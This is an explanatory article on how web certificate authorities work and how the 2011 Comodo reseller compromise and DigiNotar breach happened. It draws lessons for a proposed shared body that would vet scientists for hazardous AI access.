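# Certificate authority failures and what they predict for a shared body that vets scientists for hazardous AI access

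## How does a certificate authority vouch for a website?

A certificate authority checks who controls a website and then issues a certificate, a signed statement that web browsers accept as proof. False certificates can harm people who have never dealt with the authority that issued them. A shared body that vetted scientists for access to AI capabilities useful in making biological or chemical weapons would be in a similar position, because several AI companies would rely on its decisions when granting access to restricted systems. Such bodies are still proposals and prototypes, but certificate authorities have a long public record of failure.

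### One connection, step by step

Suppose someone types mail.google.com into a browser. The request travels through a wireless network, an internet provider and other companies' equipment, and whoever controls any of these can answer in Google's place. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the browser can set up an encrypted channel with an impostor. The browser first has to know which cryptographic key belongs to the mail site.

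A site's operator generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The operator can use the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, which is a long number that depends on both the key and the exact text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A site can therefore prove its identity by signing data from the current connection, provided that the browser has the right public key. *DTKI* (Yu, 2014) gives the example of a customer logging in to a bank. If the browser accepts a false public key for the bank, an attacker can intercept and alter the traffic, including the customer's password.

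A certificate identifies who a public key belongs to. According to *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, a study of the certificate market by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, a typical certificate contains the site's name, its owner, the issuer, a validity period and the site's public key. (HTTPS is the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol.) The issuer signs all these details with its own private key.

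When the browser connects, the mail site sends its certificate, and the browser uses the issuer's public key to check the signature. The issuer usually has its own certificate, signed by another authority, so the browser checks that signature too, and continues up the chain until it reaches a certificate on its list of trusted ones. The last one is a root certificate, and those between it and the site's certificate are intermediate certificates. A root certificate carries only its own authority's signature. The browser accepts it because the maker of the browser or the operating system put it on the list. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes root authorities as implicitly trusted by all parties, with the intermediates inheriting that trust.

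The browser also checks that the name in the certificate matches the name in the address bar and that today's date falls within the period of validity. Since March 2026 a site's certificate may last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets these limits in its common rules, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The site must also show, by a signature, that it holds the private key matching the certificate. If every check passes, the page loads without a warning. If the chain does not end at a root that the browser accepts, the user can see a warning or an error page, according to Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

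The absence of a browser warning means only that an authority the browser accepts has attested that this key belongs to this domain name, and the site's owner may still be a fraudster. For the cheapest type, the domain-validated certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by asking the applicant to publish a random value on the site. For organisation-validated and extended-validation certificates, the authority must also investigate the organisation behind the site, by telephone, by letter or face to face.

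The value of even the basic check depends on how the authority carries it out. CERT/CC, a centre that publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, reported that several authorities had issued certificates to anyone who controlled certain email addresses at a domain. An attacker who got hold of such an address could obtain a valid certificate and imitate the site without triggering a browser warning.

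### Who does what, and who pays

An authority can check applicants itself or delegate the work to a registration authority, a partner that verifies identities but does not sign certificates. The certificate still carries the authority's name, and a browser cannot detect how carefully the partner checked the application. The CA/Browser Forum's rules still allow authorities to delegate some checks on an applicant's identity, but since August 2017 they have forbidden outside parties to check whether the applicant controls the domain. The rules were not yet in force when Comodo and DigiNotar failed in 2011. The Forum adopted the first version that November, and it took effect in July 2012.

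The relying party is whoever acts on what an issuer has certified. On the web, that is in practice the browser, which accepts or rejects a connection in a fraction of a second. The CA/Browser Forum defines the term more narrowly, as a person or organisation that relies on a valid certificate, and excludes a browser maker whose software merely displays certificate information. The difference matters when identifying who was harmed, because the user suffers the consequences of the browser's decision.

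Browser and operating system makers choose which authorities their software accepts through root programmes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires authorities to confirm that an applicant is authorised to use every domain name in a certificate, and to publish enough about their practices for outsiders to assess them. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, a guide for hard cases, makes risk to typical users the test and reserves the right to refuse an authority without giving reasons. Google can remove a root from Chrome or limit which of an authority's certificates Chrome accepts. This power gives the industry's rules their force, since the Forum's own text describes them as not mandatory until the suppliers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them.

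Root programmes rely on auditors for much of their information. Mozilla requires an audit before it admits an authority and at least once a year afterwards. The audit must use either the WebTrust criteria or those of the European standards body ETSI. The authority hires the auditor, but if Mozilla finds an audit inadequate, it can demand a new one at the authority's expense, from a different auditor if necessary.

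Websites traditionally paid for their certificates. When Asghari and colleagues collected prices in February 2013, a one-year domain-validated certificate cost between $0 and $249, and an extended-validation certificate cost between $100 and $1,520. Three sellers, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, held more than three quarters of the market in scans from December 2010. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) estimated that free, automated authorities now issue roughly 77% of all certificates.

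Visitors to a website pay the authority nothing, sign no contract with it and seldom know its name, but their passwords and correspondence are at stake. Authorities commonly disclaim liability for losses from relying on a certificate. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the companies involved pass the damage from security failures on to end users, who cannot judge an authority's security. *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption* (Schneier on Security, 2014) quotes a paper on the same market that describes this as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and includes the authorities' customers as well as users among those who lose.

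Asghari and colleagues looked for a race to the bottom, in which certificate authorities compete by cutting prices and corners, and did not find one. Expensive brands held large shares of the market even though certificates of the same type are technically interchangeable. The researchers attributed this to buyers paying for reputation and for the services that came with the certificate. This does not show that the more expensive authorities were more secure, and the researchers found no way to tell whether large authorities were safer than small ones.

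### What a false certificate allows

An attacker can impersonate the mail site without stealing Google's private key. The attacker generates a new pair of keys and, by trickery, break-in or collusion, gets an authority to sign a certificate that binds the new public key to mail.google.com. The attacker then has to intercept the user's connection to the real site. When the browser connects, the attacker's machine presents the false certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The certificate passes the browser's checks of the signature, chain, name and dates.

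The browser now encrypts everything for the attacker, who can decrypt it, read or change it, and pass it on to Google over a second encrypted connection. The user's mail arrives as usual. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. In September 2011, Galperin, Schoen and Eckersley, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained that an attacker with a certificate for a mail site can steal passwords and take over accounts. With a certificate for a site that distributes software, an attacker may be able to install malicious programs on victims' computers, and the victims might not notice. If those programs include spyware, it can keep sending information to the attacker even after the attacker has lost access to the network, so cancelling the certificate does not undo the harm.

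The false certificate is of little use for this without some control of the network path. Asghari and colleagues list several ways to get it:

- running a rogue wireless hotspot
- corrupting the records that translate site names into network addresses
- infecting the victim's machine with malware
- tapping the traffic at an internet provider

They considered this fairly easy for criminals, and network operators and governments may already have such access. A thief with a hotspot in a café can reach the people there, while a state that controls its internet providers can reach most of the country. The danger a false certificate poses to someone therefore depends heavily on whose network they use.

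An attacker who controls the network but has no false certificate can do much less. The attacker's machine can still answer the browser, but it cannot produce a certificate for mail.google.com that chains to a root the browser accepts, so the browser warns the user.

### Cancelling a certificate

An authority that learns of a stolen key or a false certificate can revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. The authority cannot recall copies of the certificate that may already be on other machines. It can only publish a notice that the certificate is no longer valid and rely on browsers to check for it.

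An authority can announce a cancelled certificate in two classic ways. The first is a certificate revocation list, a signed, time-stamped and regularly updated list of cancelled certificates that browsers can download and check. The second is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), set out in *RFC 6960* (Santesson, 2013), which lets a browser ask a server under the authority's control for the current status of a single certificate. Since March 2024, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required authorities to publish lists and have made OCSP optional.

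Both methods worked badly in practice, for reasons beyond their design. They also require the authority to know which certificates are false, and no engineering can remove that requirement. An authority that has lost track of what it signed cannot list the serial numbers to revoke. Browser makers can then only distrust the authority, which means they stop accepting any of its certificates. This also cuts off every honest site that bought one. Browser makers traditionally distrusted a root authority by changing the list inside the browser, which protected only users who installed the update.

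### Any authority can sign for any name

Google chooses which authority issues the certificates for its mail site, but by default any other authority can issue one too. Asghari and colleagues call this a crucial technical property of the system. They explain that anyone can ask any authority for a certificate for a Google address, and although the authority's procedures should stop the request, nothing technical does. If the authority signs the certificate, browsers accept it just as they accept Google's own.

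Housley and O'Donoghue (2016), in *Problems with the Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) for the World Wide Web*, a draft for the Internet Architecture Board, use the term "surprising certificates" for certificates that the owner of the name never requested. The owner doesn't know at first that such a certificate exists, and may then find it very difficult to have it revoked. Root authorities can also give intermediate authorities their power to issue certificates for any name. They can use technical means to restrict an intermediate to certain names, but Housley and O'Donoghue found that many intermediates had received the full powers of the authority above them.

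Estimates of how many organisations hold this power vary. In March 2011 EFF counted about 1,500 certificates that could be used to issue others, held by some 650 organisations. Asghari and colleagues used EFF's scans from December 2010 to estimate that there were between 200 and 300 separate owners, in more than fifty countries. Names on certificates are a poor guide to ownership. The German academic network, for example, appeared as more than 250 authorities, but a single organisation held all the keys. More recently, Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* reported that Microsoft's list of trusted roots was the longest such list, with 346. On any of these counts, a site that chooses a careful authority is still exposed to the mistakes of many others.

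Site owners can specify in advance which authorities may issue certificates for their domain name by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record alongside it. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), a measurement study, presents these records as one of several responses to the unconstrained power of authorities. The Forum has required authorities to check them since September 2017. Only about one in nineteen of the million most popular sites (53,130) had a record, according to Scott Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026 The State of Crypto* (2026). A record works only if the authority checks it before signing. Browsers do not check it afterwards, so an intruder who controls an authority's signing system can ignore it.

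## What did one stolen reseller login at Comodo make possible?

On 15 March 2011 an attacker logged in to Comodo's ordering system with a stolen username and password and ordered false certificates for some of the web's busiest sites. The login belonged to a company in southern Europe that sold Comodo's certificates and, as a registration authority, checked the applicants. In its incident report, Comodo (2011) listed nine certificates: three for Yahoo's login page, two for Google's search and mail addresses, one each for Skype's login page, Microsoft's login page and Mozilla's site for Firefox add-ons, and one with the name "global trustee".

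Comodo counted "global trustee" among the seven domains, but it is not a domain name. EFF (2011) suspected that this certificate could sign others, which would have let its holder impersonate any site. Mozilla's engineers had a copy and blocked it by its serial number, as they did the others. Blocking the serial number would not have stopped a certificate that could sign others, so the engineers presumably saw that it was an ordinary one.

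The other eight were dangerous if their holder also controlled a victim's network. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), a fake add-ons site could have tricked people into installing malicious software, although Firefox's automatic updates had a separate safeguard.

The attacker never reached Comodo's signing keys, which the company kept in special hardware. A thief with those keys could have kept signing certificates without Comodo's knowledge. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thought the company was overstating the importance of this. In *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*, a discussion that Schultze opened on Mozilla's security policy list in March 2011, he pointed out that an authority could connect its hardware to a public website, sign whatever anyone submitted, and still truthfully report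 that its keys were safe.

### Why a password was enough

A customer applied to the partner, which checked the application and submitted it to Comodo's system, which signed the certificate. Paul van Brouwershaven, who worked for another certificate seller, quoted Comodo's instructions requiring web-hosting companies in its partner programme to tick a box next to the words "I have sufficiently validated this application". Where Comodo relied on that confirmation, anyone with the partner's password could provide it without checking the application.

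The attacker added a new user to the partner's account and had the list of targets ready. Later that month, someone who claimed to be the attacker described breaking into the partner's server and finding a program file with the login written into it. According to *Responses from Comodo* (Markham, 2011), Robin Alden, Comodo's chief technology officer, replied that this description was broadly accurate. He added that the partner had written the program and that Comodo had not known it existed.

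Comodo had a second check that would probably have stopped the attack. Its system could email an address at the domain, or one in the domain's public registration record, and wait for a reply before signing. The attacker could not read Google's or Yahoo's administrative mail. Comodo had extended this check to its partners after an incident in December 2008, when Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a rival authority, reported a certificate for www.mozilla.com that had allegedly come through Comodo's hierarchy. nelson (2008) asked Mozilla to investigate, and Comodo later told Mozilla that the check covered partners "in the vast majority of cases".

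In the discussion that Schultze had opened, Alden said that just under 9% of partners were still exempt in March 2011. The southern European company was one of them. Comodo had reviewed the company's work and found it good, and the company knew its few customers well and spoke their language. Alden explained that Comodo had prepared for a partner that neglected its checks, but had not adequately considered one that an attacker had taken over. A partner's good record is evidence that it won't neglect its checks, but the record is irrelevant once an attacker has the partner's password, because Comodo then gives the attacker the trust the partner earned.

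Covering 91% of partners also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. The claimant boasted of breaking into three Comodo resellers, according to Netcraft, an internet services company. If 9% of partners are exempt and an attacker breaks into three at random, the chance that at least one is exempt is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. If the attacker breaks into ten, the chance is about 61%.

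Smith (2011), a Mozilla engineer, listed other simple checks in the same discussion. Comodo could have connected to each site and seen that the site already had a certificate from a different authority. It could have kept a list of likely targets and sent any request for them to a human reviewer. Its software could have rejected "global trustee" as an invalid domain name. Comodo did have a check for high-value names, but Alden admitted that the company had switched it off for a small number of partner accounts.

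### Eight days from discovery to disclosure

An internal check at Comodo caught the attack within hours, while the attacker was still using the account. Comodo revoked the two Google certificates and the Skype certificate just after 19:00 GMT, and the other six between 20:15 and 20:19. These times come from *Deal with bogus certs issued by Comodo partner*, the bug report that Mozilla developer dveditz opened to coordinate the response. The first query about any of the certificates reached Comodo's status server at 21:39, more than an hour after the last revocation.

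Comodo could confirm that the attacker had received only one of the nine certificates, the one for Yahoo's login page, which appeared briefly on a server in Iran. The person who claimed responsibility later published a private key that matched the add-ons certificate. This linked that person to the request but did not prove that they had received the certificate, because an applicant creates the private key before requesting one. Comodo found no sign that anyone had used the certificates against users. It based this on its status server having received almost no queries about them, but an attacker who controls a victim's network can block those queries. Mozilla and Comodo looked for signs of such blocking, in Iran and elsewhere, and found none.

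The same weakness made revocation an unreliable defence. By default, Firefox accepted a certificate if the status server did not answer. Browser makers therefore blocked the bad certificates in the browsers' own code. Comodo alerted Mozilla at 21:47 GMT on 16 March, and Mozilla's engineers added a short blocklist to Firefox. The browser checked the issuer and serial number of the certificate at each secure connection against the list, and if they matched, it showed an error page that the user could not click past. To test the patch, the engineers had Comodo issue a harmless certificate for an engineer's own site and added it to the list. KaiE, the engineer who wrote the patch, noted that it did not protect other programs built on the same security library.

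Mozilla also had to rely on Comodo for the contents of the list, and Comodo at first named only seven certificates. Gervase Markham of Mozilla noticed two unexplained entries alongside those seven in Comodo's public revocation list and asked about them. Alden told him they were a coincidence, but they were certificates for Yahoo's login page, and Mozilla had to rebuild a version of Firefox it had already prepared. Comodo had revoked both on time, so its mistake was in what it told Mozilla.

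Jacob Appelbaum, a researcher at the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, worked out much of this before any of the companies announced it. Anyone can read changes to the code of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. The Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011) describes how Appelbaum spotted a change to Chromium, made three hours after Comodo alerted Mozilla, that rejected certificates with particular serial numbers. Appelbaum then wrote a program to download nearly every known revocation list and search for those numbers, and found them in Comodo's lists.

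Appelbaum contacted Google and Mozilla and agreed to keep quiet until 22 March, the release date of Firefox 4. Microsoft wanted another day for its own update. Google had updated Chrome on 17 March. Mozilla released its Firefox updates and a first notice on the 22nd, and Comodo published its report on the 23rd, eight days after the attack.

Mozilla had kept silent for fear that attackers would block its security updates if they learned that it knew about the attack. It also worried that users would lose access to many legitimate sites if it advised them to reject Comodo's certificates or require an answer from the status server. On 25 March it called the silence "the wrong decision". By then Mozilla believed that the attacker had known about the revocations from the start, because the attacker's own status queries had shown them. Users, who could have changed their browser settings, had not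 been told, and neither had smaller software makers. For example, Comodo had not notified the Tor Project, which distributed its own browser.

### The dispute over blame

Comodo concluded that the attack was probably state-driven because the attacker's main IP address was in Tehran, the targets were communication services rather than banks, and the Iranian government had recently attacked other encrypted services. In *The Recent RA Compromise*, a post on Comodo's blog, Hallam-Baker (2011) was more cautious and acknowledged that the Iranian addresses might be a false trail. Comodo's chief executive, Melih Abdulhayoglu, told Rashid (2011) in *Fake SSL Certificate Incident Highlights Flaws in DNS* that he was confident the Iranian state had sponsored the attack but had no proof.

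Gutmann found the behaviour more typical of an amateur. He argued that someone who had stumbled on a way into an authority would order certificates for a few famous sites and put one on a test server to see whether browsers accepted it, which is roughly what happened. The published key shows that the claimant took part, but not who, if anyone, backed the claimant.

Abdulhayoglu also argued that the real weakness was the domain name system, which translates site names into network addresses. He said the attacker could have done nothing with the certificates without controlling that system. Schultze answered that an attacker could instead intercept traffic on its way through the network. The attacker did need some control of the victim's connection, but certificates exist to protect people in that situation.

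*Certified Lies* (Soghoian and Stamm, 2010) had already described how governments could force authorities to issue false certificates for surveillance. Schultze made the stronger point that the attacker's identity made no difference to the failure, since a thief could have used the same login to imitate a bank. Judging by Comodo's own evidence, the critics were right about the cause. A state may have wanted the certificates, but the attacker got them because Comodo had exempted a partner from a check it already ran for most of its other partners.

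### Why Comodo stayed trusted

Comodo soon ended the exemptions. By 29 March it was checking every order itself, and it was preparing to restrict partners to known network addresses and give them hardware login tokens. On 26 March an intruder, whom Comodo believed to be the same person, got into another reseller's account and tried to order a certificate but failed, which is some evidence that the new controls worked. Alden at first reported that attackers had compromised two more partners, but Comodo later traced one of these alarms to a reseller's login error. A participant in *Comodo Says Two More RAs Compromised*, a discussion Ross opened on 30 March, pointed out that the tokens alone would not have been enough, because an intruder inside a partner's systems can use the partner's token too. By early April Comodo had taken all checking away from its partners.

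Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root programme, said she was extremely concerned about Comodo's history and that removing its roots was a possibility. She noted in Comodo's favour that it had caught the attack itself, revoked the certificates and told the browser makers when it could have kept quiet. Schultze objected that authorities would learn to neglect their checks and confess afterwards. Both had a point. Punishing disclosure encourages concealment, but a rival, not Comodo, had reported the 2008 certificate, and Comodo had then closed the gap for most partners but not all.

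The quick detection is hard to assess. Gutmann asked how anyone could know that Comodo had not missed dozens of similar attacks. An analyst at the security company Sophos called the detection a fluke, because the attacker had drawn attention by creating a new account. Abdulhayoglu flatly denied this but would not explain how the detection worked. The list of bad certificates mattered more, because once Mozilla had all nine serial numbers, it could block those certificates without affecting Comodo's honest customers. The Tor Project's *The DigiNotar Debacle, and what you should do about it* called the Comodo affair "fairly minor" compared with the breach at the Dutch authority DigiNotar later that year.

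Comodo was hard to remove because so many websites depended on it. According to EFF, the root certificate involved had directly signed 85,440 website certificates by August 2010 and had passed its authority to 50 other issuers covering another 120,000 domains. EFF called it "too big to fail". Mozilla's *CA/Comodo Misissuance Response* estimated that distrusting the root would put 205,000 sites at risk, or 13% of the encrypted web. That was an upper estimate, because many of the 120,000 domains could have kept working through other roots.

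Comodo made matters worse by signing the nine certificates directly from its root certificate, so a browser could not reject that partner's certificates and keep the rest. Mozilla wanted Comodo to give each partner its own intermediate certificate, which would make this possible.

On 11 April Wilson announced that Mozilla was not currently seeking to remove Comodo's roots. Mozilla would require changes, and an audit of each partner before that partner could resume checking. When critics asked how this served users, Markham replied that they would not like it if a tenth of the encrypted web stopped working overnight. Nigg called this the lamest response he had heard, since any authority with enough customers could then survive any failure. The detection and the list gave Mozilla a defensible reason to keep Comodo after this attack, but they did not answer Nigg's objection. Markham wanted Firefox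 to be able to reject only the certificates an authority issued after a chosen date, which would punish the authority and spare its existing customers, but Firefox could not yet do this.

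## What happened inside DigiNotar, and who paid for it?

Three months after the Comodo attack, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and signed hundreds of false certificates. Mozilla had been able to block the false Comodo certificates because it had all nine serial numbers, but nobody, including DigiNotar, had a full list of the new ones. Someone used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, and the Dutch government, which relied on them for public services, had to replace them quickly.

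DigiNotar started in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. By 2011 it belonged to VASCO Data Security International, which sold login-security products. Browsers around the world accepted DigiNotar's website certificates. It also issued "qualified" certificates, which people used to create electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. In addition, it issued certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme for securing its online services.

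The fullest evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. Less than a week later, Fox-IT's chief executive published interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report, followed eleven months after that. By then Fox-IT had copied the disks of 265 systems and searched the firewall logs, which it had not analysed for the interim report.

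### From the first intrusion to the first alarm

On 17 June 2011 the intruder took control of two public web servers that were running outdated software with known security flaws. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers, and first tried to sign a certificate the next day. The intruder first succeeded at 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, with a certificate covering Google's sites. By midnight the intruder had signed 283 certificates, followed by a batch of 124 on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July. DigiNotar said that the last batch only repeated the one before it, and that the company had already taken steps to keep those certificates from getting out.

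Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 false certificates. They carried only 53 different names, because the intruder had made many copies of some. There were 26 for Google's domain, 25 for the CIA's website and 14 for the Tor Project's. Another 187 imitated other certificate authorities, with names such as "VeriSign Root CA". None of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered had the marking needed to sign others.

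DigiNotar had a routine check that compared the certificates its servers had signed with its back-office records, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it reported certificates that matched no record.

DigiNotar almost certainly detected the incident on 19 July. The main text of Prins's interim report gives that date, and the final report confirms it. A timeline at the end of the interim report and some news reports give 19 June instead, which would mean that the company had known for more than two months before the public did. But there were no false certificates for the check to find on 19 June.

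DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. The intruder stayed active inside the network for several days after the discovery, and the last traces date from 24 July. On 25 July DigiNotar called in the outside firm that regularly audited its security and tested its defences by trying to break in. Two days later the firm reported that the intruder had taken over two certificate servers, but Fox-IT later established that the intruder had taken over all eight.

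On 28 July DigiNotar found that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a false certificate. Even so, by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident, and the company told neither the public nor the Dutch government. Companies in the PKIoverheid scheme were contractually required to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the scheme, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service.

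### Twenty-five days of interception

DigiNotar missed a certificate for Google's sites that the intruder had signed on the evening of 10 July. On 30 July someone tested it from an internet address that Fox-IT linked to the break-in. Heavy use began early on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

Fox-IT could measure the attack because many browsers checked DigiNotar's status server to see whether the certificate was still valid. The server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran. A sample of the rest came mainly from services that relay traffic through another country to hide its origin, so some of those users were probably in Iran too. In the interim report, Prins had put the Iranian share of addresses above 99%.

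The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of people, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent a query. The queries came from 143 networks, and four Iranian networks together accounted for 60%. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no narrow target in this pattern and thought the attacker may have wanted to reach as many people as possible.

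The attacker also had to steer victims away from the real Google. Fox-IT thought the most likely method was planting false entries in the temporary records that network operators keep of which address belongs to which site. The number of queries repeatedly rose sharply and collapsed, which suggested that the entries were expiring and the attacker was planting them again. This method would also explain why people who used relay services abroad were among the victims. Fox-IT could not prove that the attacker used it without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

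The attacker could have captured passwords, mail and login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. With a stolen cookie, the attacker could have read the victim's old mail and seen documents and location records stored with Google. The attacker could also have used the mailbox to reset the victim's passwords for services such as Facebook and Twitter. Revoking the certificate did not cancel the cookies, so Prins advised every user in Iran to log out and back in and, better still, to change their password.

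Fox-IT did not determine whether the attacker used the stolen logins, and said it would need data from Google to find out. The figure of 298,140 therefore measures exposure, and nobody has established how many people suffered further harm.

Several traces led to Iran. The intruder normally connected through computers in other countries but once, apparently by mistake, connected directly for a few seconds from an Iranian home or office. A script on one of the certificate servers contained a boastful message with a phrase that investigators had also found after the Comodo attack. The person who had claimed responsibility for that attack claimed this one too. Prins thought the choice of sites and the location of the victims pointed to spying on private communications in Iran. Those two facts are good evidence of the attack's purpose, but they do not show who ordered it.

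### Who found the false certificate

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open Google's site. The false certificate had passed every ordinary check but failed pinning, an extra test in which Chrome compared certificates for Google's own sites with a record, stored in the browser, of what to accept. Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. The revocation took effect at 19:09 that evening.

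If the attacker had used one of the certificates for Yahoo or Facebook instead of the one for Google, Chrome's test for Google certificates would not have applied, and the interception might have gone on for much longer.

DigiNotar had its own evidence of the attack throughout August. Its status server was receiving hundreds of thousands of queries about a serial number that did not appear in the company's records, but nobody was monitoring the queries. A simple comparison of the two would have exposed the certificate within hours of 4 August, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended that certificate authorities make this comparison.

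Forty-one days passed between the first alarm and the public disclosure. An early announcement with a list of serial numbers, like Comodo's, would not have stopped the interception, because DigiNotar did not have the serial number of the Google certificate. Browser makers would have had to distrust the company as a whole, or DigiNotar would have had to change how its status server worked. Fox-IT brought about the server change within two days of arriving, but the outside firm that came in July had not, so calling in experts did not guarantee a fix.

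Still, by 28 July DigiNotar knew that someone in Iran was checking a false certificate, and the mass interception began a week later. If DigiNotar had told the browser makers and the government then, they could have asked whether its list was complete. Instead, DigiNotar made that judgement alone, although it had the most to lose if the list was incomplete.

### Why the internal barriers failed

DigiNotar's network looked well protected. It had 24 segments, with the public web servers in an outer zone and the certificate servers in an inner one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that this zone layout matched good practice. The certificate servers were in a room behind two interlocking doors, and staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter.

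However, the firewall between the segments had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let traffic through. The segments had to be connected in some way because customers ordered certificates on a public website and the orders had to reach the signing servers. Administrators could also control every system remotely from their desks. An intruder who found a way through the network could operate the certificate servers without going through the doors.

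DigiNotar ran separate servers for different groups of customers, but all the certificate servers belonged to one administrative domain, so a single administrator's username and password worked on every one of them. The separation therefore did nothing to contain the break-in. Prins reported that the password was weak.

The rule that two people had to approve an order had a similar weakness. Staff applied it in the office system before they sent the order to a certificate server, which signed requests automatically and could not check whether anyone had approved them. The intruder skipped the approval by sending requests from inside the server.

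DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware, as Comodo did, and Fox-IT did not find that anyone had copied them. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. But several servers published revocation lists automatically, and each list needed a signature, so the keys for those lists had to stay active. The intruder could use these keys without taking them out of the hardware, the weakness Peter Gutmann had pointed out after the Comodo attack.

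Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's issuing operations, the one that served electronic payments in shops, because DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for its key had stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. For the other operations, the company had no record of when employees had inserted or removed the cards. A handwritten logbook kept outside the network might have cleared more of them.

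DigiNotar had ample data about activity on its network. The firewall recorded almost 113 million events between the end of May and the end of July, including the intruder's searches for a way further in on 29 June. The company also had an intrusion prevention system, but it ran on default settings and stood in front of the firewall, where it produced many false alarms. The first warning that staff acted on came from the restored check on 19 July, nine days after the first false certificate.

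### Why DigiNotar could not list what it had signed

Each certificate server kept a log of what it signed and a database of the certificates, both on a machine the intruder controlled. When Hoogstraaten and colleagues compared them, they found 531 false certificates in the logs but only 332 in the databases. They concluded that someone had deleted records.

DigiNotar thought it had revoked all the false certificates because some of the records were missing. Its three rounds of revocation in July covered 128, 129 and 75 certificates, which add up to the 332 still in its databases, so it had apparently revoked every false certificate it could see. The Google certificate was one of 184 that the intruder had signed in the name of "DigiNotar Public CA 2025", and none of the 184 remained in the database. Fox-IT could identify the Google certificate only because a user had published it.

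That left 198 certificates that the investigators knew only from the logs. The logs contained the names on these certificates but not their serial numbers, so DigiNotar could not revoke them individually.

Fox-IT searched deleted files for the missing numbers and found 236 that matched no known certificate. Many probably belonged to the 198, but the files didn't link any number to a name. Others may have come from software errors or interrupted orders. DigiNotar revoked all 236 as a precaution.

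The true total could also be higher than 531. Fox-IT had identified the false certificates by their names. One for the CIA was easy to spot among a Dutch company's sales, but a false one for an ordinary Dutch business would have looked like any other sale. The logs also had gaps of several hours, including one of about eight hours on the server for qualified and government certificates.

DigiNotar had lost some of the evidence through its own practices. The signing hardware lost its logs whenever it was switched off, and the company had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store them on a separate machine. Part of the main web server's log was also missing. DigiNotar said an administrator had most likely deleted it to free disk space.

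Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious log entries were a sign that something had happened, but that the absence of such entries proved nothing, since the intruder could have removed them. Fox-IT found no false government certificates, and the logs on the server that issued government certificates passed an integrity check. But the server contained two serial numbers that nobody could explain, and because the intruder had controlled it, nothing on it could prove that its certificates were sound.

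### Turning the status server around

The status server normally worked from a list of bad certificates. If a browser queried a serial number that was not on the list, the server returned "good", as the technical standard of the time prescribed. This works as long as the authority knows what it has signed. Because of the deleted records, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for certificates the company did not know it had signed.

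On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule, so the server now returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's back-office records. This cancelled all the unknown certificates at once, without anyone having to find them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, noted that software now had to check each DigiNotar certificate with the server, because the published list of revoked certificates was no longer enough. The change did not protect users whose browsers skipped this check or ignored a missing response.

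The new rule had another gap. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the intruder might have been able to copy a genuine certificate, keeping its serial number and dates but changing the key. A server that checked only serial numbers would have approved the copy as well as the original. The copy could also carry a date from before the break-in, so an early date did not prove that a certificate was genuine.

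Fox-IT did not report finding any such copies but could not rule them out. Since nobody could tell DigiNotar's good certificates from its bad ones, the investigators concluded that software makers had to remove the company's roots from their lists, with an exception for the payment certificates. DigiNotar's honest customers lost their certificates, unlike Comodo's.

### The Dutch government changes its mind

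DigiNotar announced the breach on 30 August. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts that VASCO expected the impact on DigiNotar's website certificate business to be "minimal", and that DigiNotar said government sites were not at risk, an assurance that held for four days.

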